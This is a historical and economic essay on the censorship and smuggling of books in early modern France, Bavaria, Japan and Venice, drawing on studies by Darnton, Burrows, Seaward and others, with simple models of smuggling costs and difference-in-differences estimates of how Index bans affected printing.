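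Books also "poured into France" through Besançon, Grenoble and Sedan, none of which was on the 1723 list of official entry towns. Besançon is close to the Swiss border, and Charles-Antoine Charmet, a bookseller who was one of the Neuchâtel firm's most reliable customers, had his shop there.

Inspectors at the official entry points spent much of their time on harmless books. Burrows finds that, where the Paris customs registers give details, almost half of the books held up were new works that nobody had yet approved or, less often, books with inadequate permissions or lapsed privileges. These clearly outnumbered the prohibited and pirated works combined.

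The inspectors' interests also differed from place to place. In Paris, the guild officers had good reason to look hard for pirated editions. In Lyon and Rouen, the inspectors were also booksellers, but their colleagues made money from pirated books, and Darnton reports that foreign publishers could count on allies among them. The crown could therefore expect thorough inspections only where the local trade stood to gain from them.

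Bavaria had a smaller book trade and a simpler goal, to keep out Protestant writing, but its controls had similar problems. Its customs posts were overburdened, and noble and Church estates had many exemptions from inspection. The church council in charge of censorship consisted mostly of elderly men who served without pay and had demanding work elsewhere. Penalties stayed low and mostly fell on booksellers. Katholische Akademie in Bayern points out that a board in Munich could control the whole territory only if it had reliable officials below it.

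### What a smuggled book had to sell for

Weak enforcement is not enough to explain smuggling, because someone still has to find it worth doing. A simple model shows when that is likely. Suppose each copy of a book has a value *v*, which is what the publisher spent to produce or buy it, and costs *s* to smuggle. Officials seize a fraction *q* of the copies. The publisher pays *v* + *s* for every copy he sends, but only the fraction 1 − *q* reaches a buyer. To recover his costs he must charge:

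price = (*v* + *s*) / (1 − *q*)

In a hypothetical example, a book is worth 20 sous and costs 4 sous to smuggle. With no seizures, the publisher breaks even at 24 sous. If officials seize one copy in ten, he needs 24 / 0.9, or about 27 sous, for each copy that gets through.

Whether he can get that price depends on what else the reader can buy. If the book is a pirated edition of a legal work and the Paris edition costs 30 sous, nobody will pay more than 30 for the smuggled copy. A forbidden book has no legal edition to compete with. Suppose enough readers will pay up to 60 sous for it.

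| Chance of seizure | Break-even price | Pirated edition (limit 30 sous) | Forbidden book (limit 60 sous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 sous | Profitable | Profitable |
| 10% | 27 sous | Profitable | Profitable |
| 20% | 30 sous | Breaks even | Profitable |
| 40% | 40 sous | Trade ends | Profitable |
| 60% | 60 sous | Trade ends | Breaks even |
| 80% | 120 sous | Trade ends | Trade ends |

A ban ends the trade when the chance of seizure goes above 1 − (*v* + *s*) / *w*, where *w* is the most that enough readers will pay. Below that limit, it only raises the price. Increasing the chance of seizure from zero to 10% adds less than 3 sous to the price, while increasing it from 70% to 80% adds 40. A government that catches a few more crates each year may therefore see no effect for a long time, and then see the trade end quite suddenly.

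Officials can also raise *s*, the smuggling cost. If better patrols push it from 4 sous to 16, the publisher needs 40 sous per copy sold to break even, although officials still seize only one copy in ten. The pirated edition is then no longer profitable, but the forbidden book still is.

The *passeurs* offered insurance, which spread the risk of seizure without removing it. An insurer who refunded the 20-sou value of each seized copy would need to charge 2 sous a copy to cover his losses at a 10% seizure rate, on top of the 4 sous for carrying the books. The publisher's break-even price would still be about 27 sous, but he would know his costs in advance, and a single large seizure could not ruin him.

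Punishment changes the result more. French inspectors also took the books packed beside a prohibited one, so a publisher who hid forbidden books among innocent ones risked losing both. If each seized copy costs the publisher another 20 sous in lost goods or fines, the pirated edition becomes unprofitable at a seizure rate of 12% instead of 20%.

The model treats demand as fixed, but a ban can increase it. If notoriety raised the most buyers would pay for the forbidden book from 60 sous to 80, officials would have to seize 70% of copies, instead of 60%, to end the trade. The Neuchâtel firm even received orders for scandalous pamphlets about Queen Marie-Antoinette that, as Burrows discovered, nobody had written. They came from a dealer called Bruzard de Mauvelain, who specialised in taboo literature and was often disappointed by what the firm could send him.

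A government could even end up paying the smuggler's costs. The Tudor chronicler Edward Hall tells how the bishop of London bought Tyndale's New Testaments through a merchant in Antwerp in order to burn them, and how Tyndale used the money to print more. Historians doubt some of the details, but the economics are sound, because the seller is still paid for copies that the buyer burns.

### How much smuggling was there?

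No record of the total exists, but Darnton guesses that more than half the books in circulation in France between 1769 and 1789 came from foreign presses. The government considered far fewer of them dangerous. Burrows calculates that the irreligious, obscene and politically scandalous works that booksellers called "philosophical books" made up about a tenth of the illegal and half-legal trade, and at most 5% of all books entering circulation. Most of the other books in that trade were pirated copies of permitted titles. In the model, most smuggled books therefore had a low price limit, so a moderate rise in costs could drive them off the market.

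Those costs were already high for books, which were heavy and cheap. Wagoners would not accept a bale under fifty pounds, and anything lighter had to go by coach at a much higher rate. The bookseller normally paid for carriage in cash on delivery, and Darnton compares the letters to "an endless wail about the cost of shipping". This made it expensive to send parcels small enough to slip past an inspector, and the bales that wagoners would take were hard to get around him. Curran adds that the problem was less severe for luxury books, which had wider margins, but that the Swiss printers dealt in few of them.

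After further research, Curran concluded that smuggling in bulk was very costly and difficult, and that only desperate dealers tried it, and very rarely. Burrows accepts this in *The geography and control of the clandestine book trade in France, 1770-89* (2021), a study of the Paris customs records. He argues that wholesale consignments generally had to use the established channels, which the law restricted. Dealers could send books from Rouen to Paris only by water, and only twenty-four licensed porters were allowed to move wholesale quantities around the capital.

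Darnton takes a different view, telling Publishers Weekly that the underground system "worked quite effectively, despite occasional disasters". His evidence is mostly what French booksellers ordered from the firm in Neuchâtel. The firm encouraged them to order widely, boasting in 1773 that it could supply any book of importance that appeared in France. But these orders measure demand, and the firm could not always fill them. Curran gives the example of a customer who asked for two attacks on Christianity by the baron d'Holbach, a French atheist. The firm did not trade in either book until after 1775, when Genevan editions became available. More than 90% of the works it sold came from its own presses or from elsewhere in French-speaking Switzerland, so even a large Swiss wholesaler had trouble getting Dutch and English editions.

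The firm's sales also fell sharply, from 13,601 copies of Voltaire's works in the 1770s to 1,954 in the 1780s, and from 2,645 copies of d'Holbach's to 203. These figures cover all its markets, and Voltaire's death in 1778 may have changed what readers wanted. But Burrows dates the collapse of the firm's clandestine trade with France to the period after 1778, soon after the crown reformed its rules in 1777. The reforms attacked piracy partly through price, by letting provincial printers legally reprint many of the popular titles that Swiss firms had been sending into France.

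Curran points to an unresolved conflict in Darnton's work. Darnton describes porters smuggling books over the mountain passes, but he also says that a few changes of regulation easily ruined the Swiss trade. If smugglers could walk around the customs posts, new rules at those posts should not have mattered much.

The conflict largely disappears if most banned books travelled by the official route. Publishers could send a bale through Lyon with forbidden sheets packed among permitted ones and a friendly bookseller to inspect it. This cost little more than sending any other bale and carried little risk. The trade could be large, but it depended on who inspected the bales. When the crown changed the arrangements, publishers could still use the mountain paths, but carriage there cost too much for most of the books they sold.

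## When did control of foreign print work?

Older histories of French censorship mostly treat attempts to police foreign books as hopeless, because demand for books kept growing, the rules were confused and dealers were determined to evade them. Robert Darnton's work on the Neuchâtel firm strengthened this view. He described publishers who supplied France "under the cloak", in a trade largely separate from the legal one, and argued that their forbidden books helped to undermine the monarchy.

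Other historians have since found controls that worked. In *Licensing Loyalty*, McLeod describes the crown as working with provincial printers to control print, and in earlier research she judged the provincial inspectors of the book trade fairly effective. Vivian Gruder found that the authorities kept salacious pamphlets about Queen Marie-Antoinette from spreading until the eve of the Revolution. Seaward argues that French censorship between 1770 and 1789 was "highly focused and could be remarkably successful".

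The two sides are partly counting different things. The historian Roger Chartier suggested that illegal books made up half of all sales in pre-revolutionary France. *French censorship on the eve of the revolution* objects that this figure combines pornography and political libels with pirated copies of harmless works. A government could lose control of half the trade and still keep the few books it feared away from most readers. The two sides mainly disagree about whether France did so.

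### What the French government tried to stop

Seaward worked mainly from letters between French foreign ministers and their diplomats in the countries that printed for France. She counted 193 occasions between January 1770 and July 1789 when officials tried to control a foreign publication or seriously considered it. Newspapers and journals account for 125, and books and pamphlets for 68. Books and pamphlets therefore averaged fewer than four cases a year, although Darnton guesses that more than half the books in circulation at the time came from abroad.

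| Where the publication came from | Books and pamphlets | Journals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | 12 | 46 | 58 |
| Holy Roman Empire, including Brussels and Liège | 15 | 38 | 53 |
| Britain | 23 | 15 | 38 |
| Swiss states, including Geneva and Neuchâtel | 15 | 13 | 28 |
| Prussia, including Cleves | 5 | 14 | 19 |

The regional figures add up to slightly more than 193 because a campaign in two regions counts in both. London was the main source of books that worried French ministers, and the troublesome newspapers came mostly from Dutch and German towns.

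French politics came up in 145 of the cases and personal libel in 89, and many publications involved both. Religion came up in only nine, and pornography in one. The Indexes had concentrated on heresy, but by the 1770s French diplomats largely ignored it and worked to protect the court's reputation and limit news about affairs of state.

These figures measure official attention, not success. They include cases in which the minister decided to do nothing and leave out books that no official noticed. The letters are also biased, because diplomats wanted to seem vigilant and ministers disliked admitting failure. Seaward concludes that the government achieved its aims in most of the cases it took most seriously, but those aims were modest. It usually wanted at least one person punished for producing the work, as a warning to others, and it could achieve this after many copies had reached readers.

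### From a diplomat's report to a raid

About a third of the cases began with a diplomat who spotted something in a local bookshop or newspaper. In others, the head of the Paris police, who had spies in the trade, alerted the foreign minister. The minister then decided whether to pursue the work. He often had to judge the work by its title or author, because waiting for a copy would have given the book time to spread.

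If he decided to act, he wrote to the diplomat, often with only an instruction to do everything possible. The post was slow, so the more confident diplomats started work before his reply came. In 41 of the 68 cases involving books and pamphlets, diplomats asked the local authorities to seize copies and find the printer or author.

Local officials rarely refused outright. They expressed outrage at the offence, asked for more information and insisted on a proper warrant before any search, which gave a printer time to hide his stock. The abbé Desnoyers, a French diplomat in The Hague, believed that officials there warned booksellers which titles he was looking for. Some officials had a personal interest in the trade. When France complained in 1771 about a Genevan reprint of the *Encyclopédie*, a French reference work of the Enlightenment, one of the brothers publishing it sat on Geneva's governing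 council. More than twenty presses worked on the edition every day. The French representative doubted that the Genevans would give up such a profitable project, and the minister dropped the matter.

A diplomat who was obstructed could appeal to someone more senior. In 1780 the French representative in Liège discovered that a local press had printed a pamphlet calling for rights for Jews. He went to the prince-bishop who ruled the territory, and the mayor then confiscated more than a hundred copies. Two years later, officials in Neuchâtel were slow to find out who had printed three works by the comte de Mirabeau, one of them an attack on imprisonment by royal order. Neuchâtel belonged to the king of Prussia, so the French foreign minister, the comte de Vergennes, appealed to the Prussian ambassador in France, who wrote to his king and travelled to Neuchâtel himself. Neuchâtel's council eventually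 punished the printers of at least one of the three works.

Small states had good reason to cooperate. They depended on trade with France, many were its allies, and French troops entered Geneva in 1782 to put down a revolt. But their cooperation had limits. In 1786 the government of Berne agreed to ban a pamphlet on French criminal law and confiscate any copies it found. It would not punish the bookseller, however, because it saw nothing wrong with the text, and the French minister of justice privately agreed.

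### How France silenced Morande

In July 1771 Charles Théveneau de Morande, a French writer living in London, published *Le Gazetier cuirassé* ("The Armoured Gazetteer"), a collection of scurrilous stories about the king, his ministers, the clergy and the nobility. The timing made it worse for the government, because earlier that year the chancellor, Maupeou, had forcibly reorganised the *parlements*, France's high courts, and exiled the judges who resisted. Morande accused the ministry of despotism, and his targets included the foreign minister, the duc d'Aiguillon.

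By January 1772 a second edition was on sale in Geneva. Pierre Michel Hennin, the French representative there, examined the paper and type to trace its origin, and found that a bookseller named Téron was selling it. He waited for instructions before asking for an arrest, because he feared that an arrest would advertise the book. When d'Aiguillon approved, the Genevan authorities jailed Téron for a time. Papers in his shop showed that he had received a hundred copies from Marc-Michel Rey, a publisher in Amsterdam. The Genevan council insisted, rather implausibly, that Téron had never ordered them.

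The French ambassador in The Hague then persuaded Dutch officials to search Rey's shop. They found copies, and the States-General, the Republic's central assembly, decided that Rey should be punished. This took little more than a month. Foreign complaints to the Dutch usually achieved much less, which suggests that France was prepared to push hard over this book.

London was more difficult because Britain was a rival of France and its government gave little help. Morande was preparing a scandalous biography of Madame du Barry, the king's mistress. French agents in London negotiated with him while planning to kidnap him. In March 1774 the playwright Beaumarchais reached an agreement with him on the crown's behalf. Morande burned the whole edition of the new book and promised never to attack the French government in print again. In return, the crown paid his debts and gave him 4,000 livres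 a year. He later became a French spy.

The agreement kept the du Barry book off the market, but few other books could have justified the expense. Seaward reports that the first edition of a London libel was usually about a thousand copies. If Morande's was that size, his annuity alone cost the crown 4 livres a copy every year. Other writers also learned from the agreement how much France might pay for their silence. Over the next decade, several exiles in London threatened to publish libels unless France paid them, and the French ambassador came to think it best to ignore them. Vergennes refused to pay an author who threatened to expose Vergennes's own supposed love affairs, but he would not ignore attacks on the queen.

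France also concentrated on a book's first appearance and seldom pursued later editions as it had pursued *Le Gazetier cuirassé*. Seaward thinks this was probably the system's main failing. A printer who waited until the diplomats had lost interest could reissue a libel with much less risk.

### Foreign newspapers needed the French post

French diplomats found newspapers easier to control than books. They could usually go straight to the editor, because he had something to lose. They involved the local authorities in only 36 of the 125 journal cases (29%), compared with 60% of the book cases.

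Only four newspapers inside France had permission to print political news, and the government watched them closely. Readers who wanted more subscribed to French-language papers from abroad, such as the *Gazette de Leyde* from the Dutch city of Leiden. Seaward cites an estimate that about 14,000 copies of foreign papers circulated in France in 1781, compared with around 30,000 of domestic ones. To reach subscribers legally, a foreign publisher had to make an agreement with the official *Gazette de France* and pay fees to it and to the foreign ministry. The royal post then delivered his paper. By 1785 sixteen foreign titles had this permission.

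The foreign ministry could therefore cut off a paper's French subscribers without help from any other government. When a diplomat noticed an offensive article, he would complain to the editor, who normally printed a retraction. If the offence was serious or repeated, the diplomat threatened to have the paper excluded from France. In 1776 Desnoyers warned the editors of the main French-language papers in the Dutch Republic, and the publisher of the *Gazette de La Haye* apologised. The ministry rarely carried out the threat, but editors learned what it would accept and began to censor themselves.

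France excluded some papers for a time during the quarrel over Maupeou's reforms, and those papers afterwards reduced their coverage of the opposition to him. This is better evidence than the diplomats' claims of success, because historians can compare what the papers printed before and after the exclusion.

The *Gazette de Leyde* was the hardest to influence. It had subscribers all over Europe, so losing the French ones would have hurt it less. Its editor, Jean Luzac, also befriended French diplomats, several of whom defended him to their minister. The historian Pierre Rétat argues that the constant complaints about Dutch papers show how little effect French pressure had. Seaward replies that France could only react to what had already appeared, so complaints were bound to continue. The number of complaints can't settle this, because it would be high whether editors ignored France or obeyed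 while the ministry kept finding new things to dislike.

The French ministry also used these papers to spread its own version of events. Complete control would have defeated that purpose, because readers would have stopped believing a paper that never printed anything the ministry disliked.

### Tolerating most books to control a few

French officials could concentrate on a small number of titles because they tolerated so many others. Tacit permissions became common under Malesherbes, who headed the book trade administration from 1750 to 1763. Chartier estimates that later in the century almost as many books appeared with such informal permissions as with a privilege. Readers curious about new ideas could often buy books that the authorities had quietly allowed, and printers could make a living from these books without risking prison.

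The government was also lenient about piracy. After the reforms of 1777, it gave booksellers a period to sell their existing pirated copies without punishment. Thierry Rigogne, a historian of the provincial trade, argues that officials overlooked piracy in the provinces to keep printers too busy to produce anything subversive. Established printers were unlikely to rebel. Many belonged to family dynasties with connections at court and in their towns, and McLeod's research suggests that they had little reason to want open competition or radical ideas.

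This tolerance came under strain in the early 1780s, when new libels arrived from London and a flood of pamphlets about Geneva's political troubles reached the market. On 12 June 1783 Vergennes ordered all foreign books to be sent to Paris for inspection. Until then, Lyon's indulgent inspectors could open a crate bound for a local bookseller. Now the crate had to go to the stricter Paris guild, which raised both the chance of seizure and the cost of transport.

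Officials enforced the order until at least 1786. A year after it was issued, the French representative in Liège told Vergennes that local booksellers were struggling to send their books to France, and hinted that the government should encourage trade that might benefit the French economy. *French censorship on the eve of the revolution* concludes that the government's campaign in these decades "crushed the extra-territorial publishing industry". It also records angry protests from publishers inside France, presumably because legal imports had to make the same expensive detour.

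Seaward treats 1783 as the turning point, and her count of book cases falls afterwards. The new inspections probably made a serious difference to foreign publishers, but the fall in cases is weak evidence of it, because Vergennes also decided at that time to ignore offensive books abroad wherever he could. The number of cases would have fallen even if just as many books had appeared. In September 1783, for example, a French diplomat reported that two printers in Rotterdam were producing a sequel to Morande's book, and Vergennes sent no instructions to pursue it. The Neuchâtel firm's illegal trade with France had also begun to collapse after 1778, several years before the order.

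### Inspecting Chinese books at Nagasaki

Japan had a much tighter system. The Tokugawa shogunate, the country's military government, suppressed Christianity and wanted to keep out Christian books. The main risk was books from China, where Jesuit missionaries had produced many original and translated works in Chinese, which educated Japanese people could read. Chinese merchants traded at Nagasaki, so officials could inspect their books in one port.

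In 1630 the shogunate banned 32 titles by the Jesuit Matteo Ricci and others, along with any other book that promoted Christianity. More than a third of the 32 titles covered subjects such as geometry, astronomy and hydraulics, and one was a Chinese translation of Euclid. Books that merely mentioned Christianity or described European customs remained legal. Sakanishi (2018), an article first published in 1937, gives the same terms for the ban.

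The inspectorate was very small. According to Ōba's *Sino-Japanese Relations in the Edo Period*, the head of a new temple in Nagasaki took charge of it in 1630, and the scholar Mukai Genshō joined him in 1639. By 1664 the staff consisted of the temple's chief priest and two merchants. Inspectors also looked for rare and useful books, and Mukai chose some for the shogun's library. The number of books was manageable, at least later on. Samurai Archives' *Chinese in Nagasaki* gives an average of eleven Chinese ships a year from 1764 and imports of up to a thousand books a year, or about ninety books a ship at most.

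In 1685, Mukai's son Gensei discovered a banned work. Ōba describes the book, a Portuguese Jesuit's translation of Aristotle's treatise on the heavens, as advocating Christian ideas. Officials burned its six volumes in front of the people involved. They banned its owner and two ship's captains from Japan for life, and sent the ship home with its whole cargo. Gensei received rice, a stipend and a hereditary rank.

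This penalty explains how so few inspectors could have much effect. Suppose a banned book would earn a merchant 1 unit of profit and his cargo is worth 1,000. If he would lose the cargo on discovery, carrying the book loses him money on average once the chance of discovery exceeds about one in a thousand. The inspectors needed to find only an occasional banned book, as long as merchants knew which books to avoid.

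After 1685 that became harder to know. The inspectors began to object to passing references, and by 1712 they had caught sixteen works, most of which had little to do with religion. One contained the Chinese characters for "Jesus", and another quoted poems by Europeans. In 1695 they stopped a guide to the sights of Beijing because it described a church and Ricci's grave. Interpreters questioned the crew through the night, and officials later interrogated 36 servants and seamen. Two senior interpreters reported that the book contained "not the slightest encouragement of Christianity". The government in Edo still had it destroyed and banned its owner and the captain from returning. The owner and captain had checked only the title, which gave no hint of a problem.

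Shogun Yoshimune relaxed the rules in 1720. Books could again mention Christianity if they did not promote it, and merchants could import the mathematical and astronomical works from the original list. Penalties also became milder. When a ship arrived in 1771 with the collection that had contained many of the banned titles, officials reprimanded its owner, blotted out the Christian passages in ink and returned the books.

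Some banned works got through. Ricci's essay on friendship entered in 1710 inside a large Chinese collection. Someone disguised a handwritten copy of another Jesuit work, on the seven deadly sins, by splitting the characters of its title into parts, so that "seven" became "one" and "six". Booksellers' lists of the forbidden titles circulated and made people more curious. Several versions of these lists included a book that never existed, apparently because a copyist had mistaken a Chinese word meaning "in total" for a title.

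Ōba still judges the ban "rather effective", because he searched the catalogues and libraries of the shogun and the great lords and rarely found the main banned collection. This is useful evidence, but these libraries belonged to the people who enforced the ban. A scholar who owned a forbidden book would have had good reason to keep it out of any catalogue.

### Five conditions for success

The smuggling model in the last section helps explain why these controls worked better than most. Four of the conditions below affect the cost of smuggling, the chance of seizure or the price readers will pay. Another, leverage over someone abroad, can stop a book before anyone ships it.

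**Few entry points.** Inspectors can examine more foreign print when it all arrives in one place. Nagasaki had this advantage from the start, and Vergennes tried to create it by sending every crate to Paris. His system was weaker because France had long land borders, and determined carriers could still avoid the customs posts at extra expense.

Inspection works better when a government is looking for only a few titles and knows which dealers send them. Suppose inspectors can search 200 bales a year and 1,000 arrive. If any bale might contain something illegal, each has a 20% chance of being searched. If the few banned titles come from dealers who send 250 of the bales, the inspectors can search 80% of those. In the earlier example, the forbidden book was still profitable at a 20% chance of seizure but not at 80%. Japan's inspectors lost some of this advantage after 1685, when they started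 to treat a single mention of Jesus as an offence.

**It helped to have leverage over someone abroad.** France could put pressure on Liège or Geneva because they were small and needed its goodwill, but it had little influence over Britain and ended up paying Morande instead. A government could also put pressure directly on the people who produced or sold the print. France influenced Dutch editors through their subscriptions, and Japan influenced Chinese merchants through their cargoes, without much help from the Dutch or Chinese governments. The editors and merchants wanted to keep their access to the market far more than they wanted to sell one forbidden item.

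**Tolerated substitutes.** Tacit permissions gave readers alternatives to banned books and gave printers safer work. Such substitutes reduce what people will pay for banned books, but they help less when the forbidden content is itself the attraction, as in a scandalous life of the king's mistress.

**Modest demand** is the hardest condition to check, because nobody recorded how many people wanted a book but never got it. Demand for Jesuit theology was presumably low in Japan, which punished Christians violently, so persecution may explain much of the apparent success of the inspectors at Nagasaki.

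The cases are too few to show how much each condition mattered, especially because Nagasaki had most of them at once. Success also depended on politics at home. Vergennes died in February 1787, and Seaward finds that French control over foreign print weakened afterwards, though she considers his death only one of the causes. By then the monarchy's political crisis was deepening, and this gave people in France new reasons to want the pamphlets it was trying to keep out.

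## How much did book bans change what was printed and studied?

Letters and customs registers record the books that officials noticed, but they are much less useful for identifying the books that printers decided not to print, or the subjects that scholars gave up, because of a ban. Economists have tried to measure these losses by counting editions. Becker and colleagues compare banned authors with other authors in cities across Europe. Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2021), in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, follow publishing firms in Venice. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, follow scholars at Italian universities and academies. All three studies find large effects, but mostly on printing, and bans are meant to change more than what is printed.

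### Printing, circulation, reading and belief

A ban can reduce printing at home, the number of copies in circulation, how many people read the works, or how many believe them, and it can affect each by a very different amount. Suppose readers in a country buy 1,000 copies of a forbidden author's works each year, 600 from printers at home and 400 from a town across the border. After a ban, the printers at home produce only 200 copies, but the foreign town now sends 700. Circulation has fallen by only 10%, to 900 copies, even though printing at home has fallen by two-thirds.

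Book bans are likely to push printing abroad when a state has more power over its own printers than over its borders, because a foreign printer loses only the shipments that inspectors seize. Darnton guessed that more than half the books circulating in France before the Revolution were printed abroad, so a count of French editions could miss much of what was in circulation.

Becker and colleagues measure printing, as do Comino and colleagues. Blasutto and de la Croix count the editions of each scholar's works in modern library catalogues, including editions from other countries and those published after the scholar's death. None of these studies measures how many copies circulated. Comino and colleagues note that Venetian publishers commonly printed 800 to 1,000 copies of a book, but no full record of print runs exists, so their data would not show whether a publisher had halved his print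 run.

There is even less evidence about reading, since one copy could have a dozen readers or none. Scholars such as Pinelli at the University of Padua also had the Church's permission to use banned books, so some of the people best able to build on a work could still consult it after it disappeared from Venetian printing shops.

Becker, Pino and Vidal Robert (2022) suggest in *The unintended consequences of censorship* that the Church "succeeded in its primary aim of quelling dissenting ideas", but a count of editions can't establish what people believed. As they acknowledge, nobody surveyed people's beliefs in the sixteenth century, and Catholic rulers were also using courts and preachers against Protestantism. Instead, they use the share of nearby places named after saints as a sign of local piety. After the Paris Index of 1544, printing of banned authors fell about twice as much in cities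 with many such places around them as in other cities. Devout printers may have obeyed out of conviction, but the Church may also have had more power to punish people there. Either way, the difference is not evidence that the ban changed anyone's religion.

### Separating a ban from a change in fashion

Authors go out of fashion whether or not anyone bans them. In the Protestant cities of the Holy Roman Empire, authors who were ever on an Index, a Catholic list of banned books, accounted for around 60% of editions from about 1517 to 1550. Their share then declined, even though these cities had little reason to obey the Church's bans. A researcher who only compared editions before and after an Index would wrongly attribute this sort of decline to the Church.

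Difference-in-differences is a method for removing changes that affect everyone. It compares the change among banned authors with the change among authors whom nobody banned. Here is an invented example, using the average number of editions per author in a decade:

| | Before the Index | After the Index | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned authors | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| Other authors | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The other authors lost one edition each, so without the ban the banned authors would probably have fallen from 6 editions to 5. They actually fell to 1. The ban therefore prevented an estimated 4 editions per author, or 80% of the 5 that printers would otherwise have issued.

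This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. They might not have if, for example, the banned authors wrote about a quarrel that was about to end. The ban can also affect the comparison group. Suppose printers use their idle presses to print more editions of permitted authors, whose average stays at 5 instead of dropping to 4. The estimate then becomes −5, although the ban removed only 4 editions of each banned author.

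Becker and colleagues apply the method to 2,118 authors from the sixteenth-century Indexes. They look for these authors in the Universal Short Title Catalogue, a database of books known to have come from Europe's early presses. Their version has about 710,000 editions from 1452 to 1650, and the banned authors contributed to 13.5% of them. The basic equation is:

*y*(*a*, *i*, *t*) = *β* × index(*a*) × post(*t*) + author effect + city effect + decade effect + controls + error

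Here *y* measures how much of author *a*'s work printers in city *i* issued in decade *t*. Index(*a*) is 1 for a banned author and 0 for anyone else, and post(*t*) is 1 after the Index appeared and 0 before. The author effect accounts for some authors being more popular, the city effect for some cities printing more, and the decade effect for general trends. *β* is the difference that remains after these adjustments, and it corresponds to the −4 in the example.

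They also check the decades before each Index, when the two groups should have followed similar trends. They mostly did, except in Rome, where printers had been slightly more likely to issue the banned authors before its Index of 1559.

### How far did printing of banned authors fall?

Before the Paris Index of 1544, the authors it banned each had an average 2.3% chance of appearing in print in a given city within 500 km of Paris in a given decade. After the Index, that chance fell by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to other authors. Becker and colleagues also describe this as a fall of more than two-thirds in the number of books, which slightly overstates their results. They separately estimate that the number of editions fell by 94%, but this estimate is too imprecise to clearly rule out no effect.

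The two-thirds figure also depends on which authors are counted as banned. The main comparison includes only the authors on the first Paris list and treats those added between 1545 and 1556 as if they were not banned. If the later additions are counted as banned too, the fall is 0.8 points, or about a third. A range of one-third to two-thirds seems a fairer summary for Paris than two-thirds alone.

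Results for other Indexes vary. The table gives changes in percentage points, relative to unbanned authors.

| Index | Chance of being printed before | Change, all cities within 500 km | Change inside the issuing state | Change outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3% | −1.5 | −2.1 | −1.3 |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6% | −1.3 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Venice, 1549 | 1.9% | −1.4 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| Antwerp, 1569 | 1.7% | −0.4* | −0.5* | −0.3* |
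| Munich, 1582 | 1.3% | −0.3* | −1.2 | −0.2* |

*Not clearly different from zero. The chance before the Index is an average for all the cities, so the change inside one state can be larger.*

The Spanish Index of 1551 made almost no difference because the Inquisition had been at work since 1478 and printers in Spain had hardly ever published the leading Protestant authors. This kind of comparison can therefore show no effect even in a country with very effective control.

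The Venetian figure has a different problem. Comino and colleagues report that Venice never enforced the Index of 1549, which publishers strongly opposed. The comparison covers about three decades after that date, so it also includes the Roman Index of 1559, which Venice did enforce. The thirty years after the Paris Index similarly include the start of France's religious wars in 1562. The estimates presumably measure the effect of the whole campaign against these authors, not just of publishing a list.

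### Did printers elsewhere take over?

The last column of the table shows no increase in the number of foreign cities printing banned authors after an Index, so printers in neighbouring states do not seem to have taken over the work. Printing of these authors also declined abroad, though by less than in the issuing state. This may be partly because many of the foreign cities were in Catholic territories that soon issued their own lists.

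But this measure could miss a shift of printing to a single city. It records only whether a city printed an author at all, so one edition counts the same as fifty. Suppose ten cities each print one edition of an author's work in a decade. After a ban, nine stop and the tenth prints thirty editions in the next decade. The average chance that a city prints the author falls by 90%, even though the total number of editions triples.

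Geneva is the obvious candidate for a boom in printing the banned authors, since it is within 500 km of Paris and became a centre of Calvinist publishing in these years. The estimate for the number of editions would include any such boom, and it also points to a fall around Paris. But this estimate is imprecise and does not separate French cities from foreign ones. The results are therefore good evidence that fewer cities printed the banned authors, but weaker evidence that smugglers had fewer copies to bring into France.

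There are some signs that printing moved over longer distances. After 1564, the average place of printing for Luther's works was about 75 km further north and 11 km further east than before. This shift is small on the scale of Europe, and it could simply reflect which territories had become firmly Protestant by then.

### Which Venetian publishers lost business?

Venice, one of the largest printing centres in Europe, mostly ignored the pope's complaints about heretical books until 1547. That year Henry VIII of England died and the Holy Roman Emperor defeated a league of German Protestant princes, which left Venice short of allies against the Ottoman Empire. To win the pope's favour, Venice created a new court to deal with heresy.

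Comino and colleagues study 27 family firms that were publishing both before 1540 and after 1575. They classify 18 as exposed because a larger share of the books these firms printed before 1547 later appeared on an Index. Using older books is sensible because publishers could not have chosen them to suit a policy they did not foresee.

Between 1547 and 1558, the exposed firms' output of new editions changed little relative to that of the other nine firms. After 1559, when Venice enforced the Roman Index, they issued 6.7 fewer new editions a year relative to the others. Comino and colleagues calculate that the exposed firms would otherwise have averaged 13.1 a year, which makes this a 51% relative fall.

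The two groups competed for the same customers, so part of this gap could be business that moved from one to the other. The study therefore also compares both with 20 publishing families from German and Swiss cities such as Basel, Frankfurt and Wittenberg, where no Index was in force. Relative to these foreign firms, the exposed Venetian firms lost 2.86 editions a year each, while the less exposed ones gained 3.82. More than half of the gap therefore came from growth at the less exposed firms.

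Gains at some firms offset much of the loss at others. A loss of 2.86 editions a year at each of eighteen firms comes to about 51, and a gain of 3.82 at each of nine firms comes to about 34. The net loss is about 17 editions a year, while the 27 firms together averaged about 200 a year over the whole period. A relative fall of half in the exposed firms' output can therefore occur alongside a drop of less than a tenth in the output of all the firms. Even that may be too high, because the comparison overstates the loss in Venice if Basel's printers took orders that Venetian firms had to refuse.

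Individual firms still suffered serious losses. Banned titles alone cannot explain them, because those titles had made up only about 3% of the exposed firms' output before 1547. Uncertainty probably caused much of the loss. The Index of 1564 prohibited obscene books without defining obscenity, so two inquisitors could judge the same book differently. Publishers could not sell a book while it awaited expurgation, which could take months or years, and a publisher who had already paid for the paper might not be able to wait that long. Inquisitors could also arrest or excommunicate publishers.

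The firms with the most banned books did no worse than those with a moderate number, which fits this account less well. Comino and colleagues suggest that this is because penalties such as excommunication did not depend on how many banned books a firm had printed. That is plausible, but the evidence that the ban caused the losses would be stronger if losses had risen steadily with that number. With only 27 firms, a few unrelated business failures could also have affected the results.

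Exposed firms closed almost four decades earlier, on average, than the others. After 1559, about seven new firms opened each year, up from five or six, but the increase came from firms that lasted less than three years.

### Fewer new authors

The Indexes began as a defence of religion, but the clearest change in Venice was in literature. Firms exposed to the bans cut back on poetry, drama and prose in Italian and other vernacular languages, but cut back much less on works in Latin. The evidence for religious books is mixed, perhaps because the Church's campaign created demand for orthodox books while discouraging others.

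After 1559 the exposed firms also became less likely, compared with the other firms, to publish writers of their own century, even those who never appeared on any Index. The same firms became more reluctant to take on authors whom nobody had yet published in Venice. Ancient poets, and poets whose books had sold for years without trouble, were presumably safer to publish because it was harder to guess how an inquisitor would react to someone new.

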